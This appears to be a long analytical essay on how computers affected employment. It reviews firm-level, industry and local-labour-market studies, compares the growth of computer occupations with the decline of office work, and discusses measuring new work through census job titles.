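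Growing output had a large effect on employment at Bell Canada, a telephone company. The National Academies describe a study by Denny and Fuss of four occupations there between 1952 and 1972. Denny and Fuss measured technological change by the share of telephone traffic that customers dialled directly. The new equipment reduced the labour needed per unit of output, most of all in the least skilled occupations. Employment in these occupations still grew, because output grew faster than the need for labour per unit fell. If labour per call falls by 40% and the number of calls doubles, for example, the company needs 20% more people. But many of the extra calls would presumably have come anyway, as incomes rose and more households got a telephone, so the equipment did not cause all of the growth in jobs.

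### Government offices and New York workplaces

A government agency that becomes cheaper to run does not usually get more customers. The number of pensions it pays or tax returns it checks depends mostly on the law and the population. One would therefore expect computers to cut clerical jobs more in government than in business, and the figures in Laudon and Marr (1995), in *Information Technology and Occupational Structure*, fit this. They compared employment in the US federal government, the country's largest buyer of computing equipment, with employment in the economy as a whole:

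| Change in employment, 1974–91 | Federal government | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical | −25.1% | +32.2% |
| Technical | +45.0% | +81.0% |
| Professional | +53.4% | +69.0% |
| Administrative and managerial | +55.0% | +84.2% |
| All occupations | +19.6% | +34.7% |

For every 100 people the government employed in 1974, it had about 8 fewer clerks by 1991 and 32 more people in technical, professional and administrative jobs. Most of the added jobs were surely not computer roles, since these groups also include engineers, lawyers and tax examiners. Some of the shift may also have come from moving clerks into technical grades when their work became more complicated.

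Laudon and Marr themselves doubt that computers caused the shift. They followed three federal agencies through periods of heavy computerisation and found that the mix of occupations changed differently at each, and not as economic or management theories had predicted. Across the economy, the number of managers grew during the decades when many writers expected computers to replace them.

Gimlin and Rule (1996), in *Computing and Social Change*, tried to measure how computer use affected total staff at private employers. They first interviewed managers at 184 workplaces in and around New York in 1985–87, then returned in the early 1990s. All of the workplaces already used computers, so the study compared heavier users with lighter ones. They measured use by the number of separate computer applications and by a checklist of 46 activities that a firm could computerise, such as billing.

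Most managers believed that computers saved labour. In the second round, 78% said they would need more staff without them. At one grocery wholesaler with about 500 employees, 44 sales representatives telephoned their orders to the office, where five clerks spent most of their time taking them down and typing them up. The company gave the representatives hand-held computers that sent the orders directly.

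The amount of computing at a workplace barely helped predict its later staff numbers. A statistical model based on earlier staff, sales and industry accounted for about 89% of the variation in staff in the second round, and adding the computing measures raised this to 90%. The model holds sales constant, so sales growth should not have hidden any reduction in staff due to computing. However, total staff includes any computer staff, so new computer jobs could have offset some of the clerical jobs lost.

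The study was probably too small to be conclusive, with complete staffing figures for only 78 workplaces. At the wholesaler, the saving was at most about five jobs in 500, or 1%, and a comparison this small could easily miss an effect of that size. The study is therefore better evidence against very large job losses than against modest ones.

### Firms that suddenly hired developers

Bessen and Righi matched the jobs listed on public LinkedIn profiles with the financial accounts of 4,262 publicly traded companies, most of them American, for 1990 to 2012. They looked for years in which software developers' share of a firm's staff grew by more than 30%, for instance from 1.00% to 1.35%. They call this a spike, and it usually means that the firm is building its own large system. Spikes occurred in only 12% of the yearly observations but accounted for 47% of the growth in developer jobs.

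For firms with several spikes, they used the largest. They compared the change at each firm after its spike with the change over the same years at firms that never had a spike or had not yet had one. Revenue rose by about 11% and employment by about 7% relative to these other firms. Output for given amounts of labour and capital rose by about 5%.

#### Could the developers themselves be the 7%?

Bessen and Righi subtract developers from the staff figures before making the comparison, so the 7% rise in employment consists entirely of other employees.

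If a firm has 10,000 employees, 100 of them developers, a 7% increase in other staff raises their number from 9,900 to 10,593. For developers to make up 1.35% of the new total, the firm must employ 145 of them. It has then added 45 developers and 693 other employees, so developers account for about 6% of the added jobs.

Some of the 693 could have computer jobs, because Bessen and Righi identified developers from a list of 1,791 job titles that left out technical support, maintenance and basic operations. Norwegian computer departments in 2013 had about 2.2 other staff for each programmer or analyst. If the firm hired in the same proportion, it would add about 100 support and operations staff along with its 45 developers, or roughly one in seven of the 693. In industries that do not sell software or computer equipment, where the overall gain was only about 4%, the same calculation puts the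 share at more than a fifth. Most of the gain would still be in work outside the computer department.

The figure is net and does not show which occupations grew. A firm that cut 300 clerks and hired 993 salespeople, drivers and managers would also show a gain of 693.

#### Did the software cause the growth?

Firms hire developers for specific business reasons. In 2007 the online marketplace eBay spent $89 million on development staff and consultants to improve its service and add products, after a decade of rapid growth. The aerospace division of Crane, a manufacturer, hired developers and bought part of a computer company because it saw a chance to sell rugged portable computers to military suppliers. Danske Bank needed developers because it had just bought several banks.

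Purchases like these can inflate the estimate, because when a company buys another, its staff grows but the people who join it already had jobs. If firms often hire developers around the time they take over other businesses, some of the 7% is existing jobs that came with the acquired businesses.

Bessen and Righi offer some evidence that the software mattered. Firms with spikes had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and leaving out firms with extreme revenue growth barely changes the estimates. They also controlled for capital investment in the productivity estimates, because a firm that sees a good opportunity will usually invest in more than software. These checks don't fully account for an opportunity or a takeover that arrives in the same year as the developers.

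#### Where the gains were

The effects vary greatly between firms, which the average does not show. The table's results are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Firms | Revenue | Staff other than developers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Spike before 2002 | 15.4 | 12.8 |
| Spike later | 6.0 | 0.5* |
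| Listed for five years or fewer | 36.6 | 29.1 |
| Listed for longer | 0.7* | −1.6* |
| Trade | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| Services | 14.1 | 17.2 |
| Finance | 22.9 | 14.6 |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 6.0* | 2.4* |
| Transport and utilities | 14.2 | −2.8* |
| Nondurable goods manufacturing | −1.9* | −9.0 |

Firms that had been on the stock market for more than five years show no gain in employment. Spikes in the later period were not followed by employment gains either, although they raised productivity about as much as the earlier ones. A 7% rise in employment from a large software project is therefore a poor prediction for an established manufacturer, or for almost any established firm in recent years.

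Young companies can grow fast for many reasons, so I would not attribute all 29 points to software. They may have gone public to pay for an expansion that included software. The results for older firms are more relevant to how far new jobs offset displaced ones, because older firms are more likely to have had clerical departments to computerise.

### Computer-intensive manufacturing

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, found a much less favourable pattern in American manufacturing between 1980 and 2009. The title refers to Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The researchers measured the share of each industry's capital spending that went on computers, then checked whether industries with high shares developed differently from the rest. They studied 359 industries, leaving out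 those that make computers because their measured productivity rose so fast that it dominated the averages.

Output per worker grew slightly faster in computer-intensive industries than in the rest of manufacturing in the late 1990s, but this lead had disappeared by 2009. The lead arose because employment in these industries fell faster than output, which was itself falling relative to the rest of manufacturing in the 1990s. For example, if an industry's output drops by 10% and its workforce by 13%, output per worker rises by about 3%.

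These figures cover total employment, so they include any programmers and technicians on the manufacturers' payrolls. New computer jobs inside the industries therefore did not prevent the relative decline. The figures leave out computer jobs at outside software and service companies, which may have been a good part of all new computer jobs.

It is harder to tell whether computers caused the decline. If they had cut costs, prices should have fallen and customers should have bought at least a little more. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two possible explanations. One is that demand responds very weakly to price, but then the quantity sold would have stayed roughly the same, not fallen. The other is that the products improved in ways the price statistics missed, so that real output only seemed to fall. But the dollar value of sales also fell in relative terms, and unmeasured improvements can't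 explain that.

Something else, such as foreign competition, was probably shrinking these industries. The regressions are descriptive and can't separate such causes from the effect of computers. They also compare industries only with each other, so they wouldn't show the effect if computers reduced employment by the same percentage throughout manufacturing.

Computer spending could also be the wrong measure, since much of the computing in a factory is built into other machines. Acemoglu and colleagues instead used surveys on 17 technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools, to compare 120 industries. Industries that used more of these technologies had a larger gain in output per worker in the 1980s and 1990s. But their output fell sharply relative to other industries in the mid-1990s, and their employment fell further.

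Around 2000, employment in computer-intensive industries stopped falling relative to other industries. This makes it harder to blame computers for the weak American job market of the following decade.

Bessen and Righi's average employment gain comes from trade, services and finance, while their results for manufacturing are close to zero or negative. Both studies suggest that manufacturers that invested heavily in computing did not add staff as a result, so their findings conflict less than they appear to.

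### Office software in local labour markets

Clerks who lose their jobs at one firm may find work at another nearby, so it helps to look at whole local economies. Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe did this for office software, in a study summarised in the NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). They took the software that employers asked for in 8 million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016, and sorted it into categories such as spreadsheets. They then compared commuting zones, the areas within which people typically live and work, according to how exposed their office jobs were to new software.

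In areas with greater exposure, employment in office support fell, but total employment and wages rose modestly. Gains in other jobs, possibly at other firms or in other industries, therefore exceeded the losses in office support. The summary doesn't break these gains down by occupation, so they can't be attributed to computer roles. Local businesses might instead have expanded because their offices were better run.

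An advertisement that mentions spreadsheets shows what an employer wants from applicants, but not when the firm started using spreadsheets. Employers may also ask for more skills when many people are looking for work, as in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Areas with many exposed office jobs might have grown for other reasons. People who write office software mostly work elsewhere, so if a firm in Ohio buys a spreadsheet program, the programming jobs are likely to be in another state, and the comparison would not connect them to the Ohio clerks.

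### Business taken from rivals

Firms that adopt a technology may gain jobs at the expense of their competitors. Suppose an industry has ten firms with 1,000 employees each, and one of them builds a better ordering system. It wins customers and grows to 1,060 employees, while each of the other nine shrinks to 990. A researcher who compares the adopter (up 6%) with its rivals (down 1%) will find a gain of about 7%, even though the industry has lost 30 jobs.

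The numbers are invented, but the firm-level estimates don't rule them out. Bessen and Righi point out that they measured effects only at the firms making the investments, and that the investments surely affected rivals, suppliers and customers too. In one check, they compare firms only with others in the same narrow industry, and the gain in employment is 6.5% instead of 7.0%. If rivals had lost many jobs, one might expect this comparison to show a larger gain. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a 1% loss at each of nine rivals could easily go unnoticed. Many rivals would also be private companies, which are not in the data.

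A firm can add jobs when its industry does not, because a single firm usually faces a higher elasticity of demand. When prices fall, employment grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below. A lower price attracts a firm's competitors' customers as well as new buyers, while the industry as a whole can attract only new buyers.

Suppose that new software raises output per worker by 5% and that the price falls in step. With a demand elasticity of 2.4, the first firm to adopt it sells about 12% more and needs about 7% more workers. If every firm in the industry then gets similar software, the first adopter loses its price advantage and the extra jobs that came with it. With an elasticity of 0.5 for the industry as a whole, sales are only about 2.5% higher than at the start, and employment is about 2.4% lower.

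In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang used US Census Bureau data on firms and found that greater use of information technology was associated with larger firms and more concentrated industries. Concentration rose in both employment and sales, and their further tests suggest that the technology was probably a cause. Rising concentration means that the leading firms have a larger share of their industry. This could happen because they took business from other firms, or because they grew while the others did not shrink.

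The effect on sales was larger than the effect on employment. When sales move from a firm that needs many workers per dollar of revenue to one that needs few, total employment falls even if no firm automates anything that year. For example, if a firm with five workers per million dollars of sales loses $10 million in sales to a firm with three per million, the net loss is 20 jobs, because the first firm cuts 50 and the second adds 30.

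Using French data, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019) found in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* that larger firms use hardware and software more intensively than smaller firms in the same industry. They argue that information technology is worth more to large firms because it helps them manage the organisational difficulties of being big. If so, cheaper computing favours the large firms in an industry. It also means that comparing heavy and light users of computers doesn't isolate the effect of computing, since some firms use more computing because they are large.

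There is a little evidence that computers did not allow firms to drive their rivals out of business. By 1993, 16 of the 184 New York workplaces in Gimlin and Rule's study belonged to firms that had declared bankruptcy, and the amount of computing a workplace had in 1985 did not predict which workplaces these were. Light users should have failed more often if heavy users were driving them out. But 16 failures are too few to detect anything except a strong effect, and a rival can lose many jobs without going bankrupt.

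Studies of whole industries capture jobs that move between rival firms in the same industry and country, but miss jobs that move to another industry or country, for example from a bookshop to an online retailer's warehouse. Studies of local labour markets capture that move if both employers are in the same area, but not if the warehouse is 300 miles away.

### Why the results differ

It matters a great deal which workers each study counts:

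| Study | Comparison | Workers counted | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osterman | US industries, 1972–78 | Clerks and managers | Substantial fall, partly recovered |
| Laudon and Marr | Federal government and whole economy, 1974–91 | All, by broad group | Federal clerks down 25%, all federal staff up 20% |
| Gimlin and Rule | New York workplaces, mid-1980s to early 1990s | All | No consistent effect |
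| Bessen and Righi | Listed firms, 1990–2012 | All except developers | Up 7% on average |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | US manufacturing industries, 1980–2009 | All | Relative fall until about 2000 |
| Dillender and Forsythe, in the NBER summary | Local labour markets, 2007–16 | Office support and all workers | Office support down, total up modestly |

None of these estimates gives the number of computer jobs created for each job displaced. Several could be true of the same firm, which might cut its clerks by a quarter, hire a few dozen developers, and still employ more people than before because its sales have grown.

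Differences in demand explain some of the rest. Bessen and Righi suggest that manufacturers have smaller gains because many years of automation have made demand for their products less elastic. Trade, finance and services have had less automation, so lower prices or better service may still attract a lot of new business. This explanation fits the pattern across industries quite well, though Bessen and Righi inferred the differences in demand from the employment results and earlier research rather than measuring them.

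Demand may also help explain why the gains at firms disappeared after 2002. Perhaps a custom ordering system was new in 1996, but most competitors had one by 2006. Bessen and Righi do not identify the cause, but their finding matches research they cite showing that American firms in general had become less likely to expand when their productivity rose. Firms with late spikes also had fewer years to grow before the data ended in 2012.

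Hardware and custom software may also have different effects. Any manufacturer can buy the same computer as its rivals, so competition is likely to make manufacturers pass the savings on to customers. A system that a firm has built for itself is harder to copy, so it can bring in business that competitors can't easily win back, and the firm can keep more of the proceeds. In Bessen and Righi's data, operating profit rose by 1.6 percentage points of revenue after a spike, while workers' share of revenue fell by 1.4 points. Wages hardly changed, and neither did capital per worker, which would be expected to rise if machines had been replacing people on a large scale. However, most companies in the sample did not report their wage bills, so the figures for labour's share are based largely on average pay in each industry.

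## Computer occupations set against the decline in office work

National counts of occupations in the United States reflect both the clerks a firm cuts and the programmers its software supplier hires. In those counts, computer occupations' share of employment has grown since 1980 by a little under half as much as office work's share has fallen. The counts alone can't show how much of either change computers caused, because there is no comparable United States without computers.

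### Computer occupations since 1970

The longest consistent series comes from the Census Bureau. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, combined five decades of censuses and surveys:

| Year | Information technology workers | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% |
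| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% |

More than half of the 2.3-point gain came in the 1990s. The share then stayed flat for a decade, although the number of workers rose by about 600,000. Beckhusen attributes the slowdown to the end of the technology boom in 2000. The slowdown also fits Beaudry, Green and Sand's argument that firms had by then built most of the systems they wanted.

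The Census figure for 1970 is far below the 765,200 computer jobs in Critchlow and colleagues' BLS count for that year. Their total included 486,000 keypunch operators, computer operators and repairers, whom the Census series leaves out. Without them, the BLS count falls to 279,200 programmers and systems analysts, 171,000 fewer than the Census figure.

This second gap comes partly from how the Census Bureau made the years comparable. The 1970 census had three information technology occupations and the 2010 classification had twelve, so the bureau converted the older figures to the newer categories. The conversion adds people whom the census did not class as computer workers at the time. The twelve occupations also include managers of computer departments, whom BLS left out. These managers made up 12% of the group in 2014, and the same proportion in 1970 would have been about 55,000 people.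 The Census series also counts people who were looking for work.

The bureau uses fixed rates to convert old occupations to newer ones. For example, it counts as computer network architects 26% of the people who were "network systems and data communications analysts" in 2000 and 2% of the "computer scientists and systems analysts". Such rates are probably least reliable for 1970, when some of the newer occupations hardly existed.

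The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* lists 14 occupations that roughly match Beckhusen's twelve. Together they had 6.82 million workers in 2025, or 4.0% of the labour force. The number had grown by nearly half since 2014, but some of that growth may not be real because the 2025 figure comes from a different household survey with a newer classification.

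A still newer count, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, puts employment in computer and mathematical occupations at 6.98 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.3% of everyone employed. It is a worse match for computer jobs because it includes actuaries and statisticians but leaves out managers of computer departments.

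### Office work since 1950

Office and administrative support is an official category that includes secretaries, bookkeeping clerks, receptionists, bank tellers and postal workers. Its share of US employment grew from less than 12% in 1950 to about 17% in 1980, then fell back to its 1950s level by 2019, according to the NBER summary of Dillender and Forsythe's research. In 2025 it made up 10.0% of the labour force, according to BLS figures.

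The size of the decline depends on which jobs count as office work. Hunt and Hunt used a broader definition, which included cashiers and teachers' aides, and found that clerical workers had doubled from one in ten employees in 1940 to one in five in 1980. *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay by the economist David Deming in Forked Lightning, uses a narrower group of financial clerks, secretaries, typists and other back-office staff. Their share fell from 12.7% in 1980 to 6.8% in 2022. This 5.9-point drop is similar to the one in the official category, but the narrower group lost nearly half of its original share, while the official category lost less than a third.

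One reason for the smaller proportional fall is that the official category includes office jobs that computers didn't remove and may have helped to create. Its largest occupation in 2025 was customer service representative, with 2.7 million workers, or about one office worker in six. Many of them look at customers' accounts on a computer while answering calls. Another million were couriers and messengers, who deliver goods that people buy online. The fall in the official share is therefore a net figure, in which growth elsewhere in the category offset part of the larger losses among typists and file clerks.

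The number of office jobs has barely changed since 1980, even though their share of employment has fallen. The 1980 census found about 98 million people in work, so a 17% share was between 16 and 17 million office workers. In the third quarter of 2026 there were 16.2 million. Total employment grew by about two-thirds over the same period. If office work had kept its 17% share, it would now employ 27.7 million people, so the "loss" is mostly 11.5 million jobs that employers never created.

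### Comparing the gain with the loss

The simplest comparison sets the 2.3 points that computer occupations gained between 1970 and 2014 against the 5 points or so that office work lost between 1980 and 2019. The gain is 46% of the loss. The two periods don't match, however, so it is worth trying others:

| Period | Computer occupations | Office work | Gain as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
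| 1970–2014 for computers, 1980–2019 for offices | +2.3 points | about −5 points | 46% |
| 1980–2014 for computers, 1980–2015 for offices | +2.1 points | about −4 points | about 50% |
| 1980–2025 for both | +3.2 points | about −7 points | about 46% |
| 1950–2025 for both | +4.0 points | about −2 points | about 200% |

The end date makes little difference, because computer occupations kept growing while office work kept shrinking. The start date matters a great deal. Office work peaked in 1980, so a comparison that starts there shows the largest possible loss. One that starts in 1950, when there were practically no computer occupations, leaves out the rise to that peak and most of the fall that followed. How much of the loss computer jobs made up for depends on what one thinks would have happened to office work without computers. If it would have held its 1980 share, they made up for about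 half of the loss. If it would have fallen back to its 1950 share anyway, for other reasons, they made up for about twice the loss.

The denominators also differ. The computer series gives shares of the labour force, which includes unemployed people, while the office series gives shares of employment. This makes little difference, as office work was 10.0% of the labour force in 2025 and 10.0% of employment in the third quarter of 2026.

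The comparison also counts some computer jobs as office jobs. In 1980 the official office category included keypunch operators and computer operators. The census counted 774,000 of them, about 0.8% of everyone employed. Most of those jobs have since gone, so roughly 0.6 percentage points of the decline in office work was a decline in jobs that computers had created. If we count these workers as computer workers instead, the gain in computer jobs since 1980 drops from 3.2 to about 2.6 points, and the loss of office jobs drops from 7 to about 6.4. The gain is then about 40% of the loss instead of 46%.

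The offset was larger in wages than in jobs. The median information technology worker earned $80,665 in 2014, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of IT Workers Has Increased Tenfold Since 1970* (2016). Most office workers were women, and the median for all women who worked full-time throughout the year was $39,055. If the missing office jobs would have paid about that much, each computer job paid as much as two of them, and the 2.3-point gain in computer jobs made up for about 95% of the wages lost with the 5-point decline in office jobs. Medians are a poor guide to total pay, but computer jobs that offset roughly half of the lost office jobs could easily have offset nearly all of the lost wages.

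The most recent year was similar to the long-run trend. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, computer and mathematical occupations gained about 204,000 workers and office work lost about 304,000. However, one-year changes in a household survey are noisy, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revisions to its population estimates every January can also shift these totals.

### How much of the office decline computers caused

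Office jobs grew as computers spread through American business from 1960 to 1980. Dillender and Forsythe (2019) note in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* that office jobs' share of employment in 2016 was at a level last seen in 1960, when it was below 13%. So the share had risen by about four points between 1960 and 1980. Hunt and Hunt recall that some people in the 1960s predicted dire consequences for clerical workers, which never occurred.

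The early computers may still have saved clerical labour, since the studies of insurers suggest that office employment might have grown even faster without them. Banks and insurers were expanding, and cheaper record-keeping probably led firms to keep more records. The typewriter had earlier had a similar effect. Forked Lightning describes how typists and secretaries went from less than 0.5% of US employment in 1900 to 3% in 1950, because typed documents became cheap and each machine needed an operator.

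With the personal computer, by contrast, managers could type their own letters. Changing a paragraph no longer meant retyping the page, and people could copy or find a file without going to the cabinet. Forked Lightning attributes the decline of office work to these changes, and the timing fits well. Dillender and Forsythe cite earlier research showing that the proportion of secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46% in 1984 to 77% in 1989, just as office work's share of employment was starting to fall.

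But the early 1980s also brought the deepest recession since the 1930s. The number of clerical workers fell between 1981 and 1982, which Hunt and Hunt say was the only real fall in a quarter of a century. In earlier recessions clerical employment had only grown more slowly. In 1986 they could not tell whether the new machines or the recession had caused the fall. The recession ended in the early 1980s, so it can't explain a decline that was still going on four decades later.

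Growth in other occupations is a better alternative explanation. If an economy has 100 workers, 17 of them in offices, and hospitals then hire 10 more people, the office share falls to 15.5% even if no clerk loses a job. Something similar happened in the United States, where healthcare occupations employed 16.5 million people by the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than office work. An ageing population would have needed many of those nurses and carers even without office computers.

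Rising education is a less convincing explanation. Dillender and Forsythe found that education rose among office workers much as it did among everyone else, which weakens the argument that people with degrees avoided clerical work and left employers short of clerks. The share of office workers with a college degree rose from less than 1% in 1950 to 21% in 2015.

Their comparison of local labour markets, in which office support shrank while total employment grew, comes closer to isolating the effect of computers. To keep booming areas from distorting the result, Dillender and Forsythe predicted each area's adoption of software from national trends and the area's older mix of jobs. They then measured what happened when adoption was higher by one standard deviation, a standard unit for how much areas differ:

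- Employment in office support fell by about 1 percentage point.
- The proportion of the population with a job rose by 1 percentage point.
- Employment in computer-related occupations rose by a large amount.

Dillender and Forsythe think the computer jobs grew because offices with more software need more technical support, which is plausible because support staff often work near the people they help. In this case, the increase in software seems to have removed office jobs and created computer jobs in the same places. But employment also grew in many other occupations, especially white-collar ones, so computer jobs were only part of the growth that offset the lost office jobs.

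Despite the gains in jobs, wages outside office support fell by about 1% for college graduates and 4% for people without a degree. Dillender and Forsythe suggest that people who could no longer get office jobs competed for other work, particularly in occupations that mostly employ women without degrees.

Most offices had computers long before these data begin, so the results can't show the effects of the first personal computers in the 1980s.

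### The McKinsey estimate of 15.8 million jobs

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) that the personal computer had created 15.8 million more jobs in the United States than it had displaced, or about 10% of the 2014 labour force. This seems to contradict the comparison above, in which computer occupations made up for only about half of the decline in office work.

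Both can be true because they count different jobs. The institute says about nine in ten of the 15.8 million jobs were in other industries, in occupations that use computers, such as call-centre representatives and financial analysts. The Census series also supports the view that most were outside computer roles. The number of information technology workers rose by only 4.15 million between 1970 and 2014. Even if the personal computer had created all of those jobs, they would make up about a quarter of the 15.8 million.

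The McKinsey estimate therefore mainly covers work that people do with computers. A financial analyst uses a spreadsheet, but companies employed people to analyse investments long before spreadsheets. The estimate counts call-centre representatives as a gain, while the official statistics count them as ordinary office workers.

A job counts as "created" by the personal computer only if it would not exist had the personal computer never arrived. That is almost certainly true of a help-desk technician's job but doubtful for a call-centre representative's, because companies without computers would still have had to answer customers' questions, perhaps with more staff and paper files. Nobody can observe an economy without personal computers, so any estimate of the jobs created depends on how many jobs in computer-using occupations one attributes to the computer.

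The estimate of jobs lost also depends on how much of the decline in office work the personal computer caused. By 2015, office work's share of employment was about four percentage points below its 1980 level, a shortfall of around 6 million jobs. For a net gain of 15.8 million jobs, the personal computer must have created about 22 million other jobs if it caused the whole shortfall, or about 18 million if it caused only a third.

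The 15.8 million figure also probably overstates how much the personal computer raised total employment. Over several decades, total employment depends mostly on how many people want jobs, and without the personal computer most of the analysts and call-centre staff would presumably have found other work, perhaps for lower pay. The figure makes more sense as a rough estimate of how many jobs had come to depend on the personal computer, minus those it replaced.

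## New job titles and the estimate of reinstatement for the whole economy

Counts of computer occupations miss the new tasks that appeared inside older occupations, and they exclude new work that had little to do with computers. Economists have tried to measure all new work, either by looking for job titles that did not exist before or by inferring it from the share of income that goes to wages. Both methods suggest that the United States has created a great deal of new work, but it is much less clear how much of it came from computers.

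### Finding new work in lists of job titles

Americans who fill in a census form describe their job in their own words. Census Bureau coders look up the answer in an index of about 30,000 titles, which assigns each title to one of a few hundred occupations. If coders keep seeing a title that is not in the index, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. In 2000, the Bureau added "Artificial intelligence specialist" under computer scientists and systems analysts.

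Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of this index from 1930 to 2018. They used software to match the titles and then checked the results by hand, because many additions only reword an older title. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because the index already had "software developer".

The Census Bureau does not report how many people hold each title, so the researchers had to estimate it. They used a method from Lin (2011), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, which assumes that workers are spread evenly over the titles in their occupation:

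workers in new titles = workers in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles in the occupation).

Lin found that 59% of the titles for computer programmers in 2000 had not been on the 1990 list. The method applies that share to the country's roughly 585,000 programmers in 2000, and so counts about 346,000 of them as doing new work, although programming was then about fifty years old. One of the new titles was "client-server programmer". The title alone doesn't show whether a programmer who moved from a mainframe to a network was doing much the same work as before or had to learn a good deal that was new.

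Autor and colleagues use this method to estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that were not in the index in 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The assumption that workers are spread evenly is weak. Using individual answers to the 1940 census, which are now open to researchers, Autor and colleagues estimated that 2.6% of workers held a new title that year. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, applied the even-spread method to the same decade's new titles and got 9.7% of labour input, nearly four times as much. The error in the 60% figure is likely to be smaller, because a title probably has few holders when it first enters the index and can gain many later.

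Other evidence suggests the method could understate new work. Lin checked it against a 1971 survey that recorded detailed job titles, and found that new titles had more workers than older titles in the same occupation. The Census Bureau also rarely removes obsolete titles, so the index includes old titles that hardly anyone still holds. Because the method may err in either direction, the 60% estimate is best read as "probably more than half".

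### Where the computer titles appear

Seven of the nine occupations that Lin lists as having the highest shares of new titles in 2000 were in computing. The other two were radiation therapists and biomedical engineers.

| Computer occupation in 2000 | Titles not on the 1990 list | Example of a new title |
|---|---|---|
| Network systems and data communication analysts | 96.7% | Web developer |
| Computer support specialists | 86.4% | Help desk specialist |
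| Network and computer systems administrators | 83.3% | Web administrator |
| Software engineers | 80.0% | Quality assurance specialist, applications |
| Database administrators | 76.9% | Data recovery planner |
| Computer and information systems managers | 76.5% | Manager, internet technology |
| Computer programmers | 59.1% | Client-server programmer |

For 1977 the leading occupations were agricultural and nuclear engineers, along with management analysts and supervisors of guards. It is surprising that computer jobs were not among them, since employment in those jobs had roughly quadrupled over the previous decade. Perhaps the 1965 list, with which Lin compared the 1977 one, already had titles for most of the people in computer jobs, so those jobs could grow very fast without needing new titles.

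Official lists can also record a title years after people start using it. Lin's data for 1991 count "programmer-analyst" as new because the official list of 1977 did not include it. But when Critchlow and colleagues surveyed computer sites for their 1974 bulletin, about one in ten programmers and analysts already had that title. The count therefore dates this work to the 1980s, which is at least several years too late.

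Lateness matters less over eight decades, since practically every computer job is new when measured from 1940. But information technology workers were only 2.9% of the labour force in 2014, so they make up about a twentieth of the 60% of employment that is in new titles. The rest includes tattooers, hypnotherapists, conference planners and sommeliers, along with many ordinary jobs.

Computers did contribute to some of these other titles. One of Lin's examples from 1991 is a technologist who runs CT scanners, which need a computer to build the image. That is a new task in an old medical occupation. Nobody has worked out which of all the new titles depend on computers, and for many of them there is no clear answer.

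### Did new work become rarer in the 1990s?

The 1990s should be an easy decade for a measure of new work, since the web arrived and the number of information technology workers more than doubled. But the published figures move in opposite directions:

| Share of employment in recently added titles | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, main lists | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Lin, alternative lists | 1.9% | 4.9% |
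| Data of Autor and colleagues | 3.8% | 11.4% |

Esposito and Zhang calculated the last row from the data that Autor and colleagues released with their study.

The fall in Lin's main figures comes at least partly from a change of source. For 1990 he compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a Labor Department catalogue. For 2000 he compared two editions of the Census Bureau's index. He found almost the same number of new titles each time, 830 and 840. But the Dictionary had about 12,700 titles and the census index about 30,900, so the new titles were 6.5% of the Dictionary and only 2.7% of the index.

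The comparisons also cover different lengths of time. Over 14 years, 8.2% is about 0.6 percentage points a year, while 4.4% over ten years is about 0.4. Lin calls direct comparisons over time "problematic" and designed the data to compare cities within the same year.

His alternative lists show a rise. For 1991 he kept only the 89 titles the Labor Department added in its last round of updates, which were the most likely to describe work that had appeared in the 1980s. For 2000 he relied on internal Census Bureau notes about why each title had changed. These lists aren't comparable with each other either, but they show that the direction of the trend depends on which lists he uses.

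Autor and colleagues used the census index throughout, which removes the biggest problem, but the index itself was not kept consistently. The Census Bureau hardly updated it between 2000 and 2010, and a reorganisation inflated the figure for 1950. If the Bureau updated the index more thoroughly in the 1990s, the result would look the same as an increase in new work.

Even for the decade from 1990 to 2000, when both studies used census lists, Lin found 4.4% and Autor and colleagues found 11.4%. Much of this gap probably comes from what each study counted as new. Lin tried to exclude titles that came from splitting or correcting an older one, while Autor and colleagues kept any title that added a specialisation, a tool or a training requirement.

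A rise in the 1990s seems more likely than a fall, because the figures that show a fall depend on the switch between catalogues. The size of the rise and the role of computers in it are both very uncertain. Information technology workers were 2.5% of the labour force in 2000. If all their titles had been new, they would have made up more than half of Lin's 4.4% but only about a fifth of the 11.4%.

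### Which innovations create new titles

A new title does not reveal what created the demand for it. Autor and colleagues therefore compared the titles with the text of every US patent for an invention issued between 1920 and 2018. They wanted to separate two kinds of innovation:

- Augmentation innovations improve or extend what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails, for example, gave nail technicians another service to sell.
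- Automation innovations do something that workers in the occupation used to do. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing machine took over tasks from mail handlers.

Software converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about related things had similar numbers. To find augmentation, the researchers compared patents with the job titles in an occupation, which they used as a description of its output. To find automation, they compared the patents with official descriptions of workers' tasks. They kept the closest 15% of matches in each case and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

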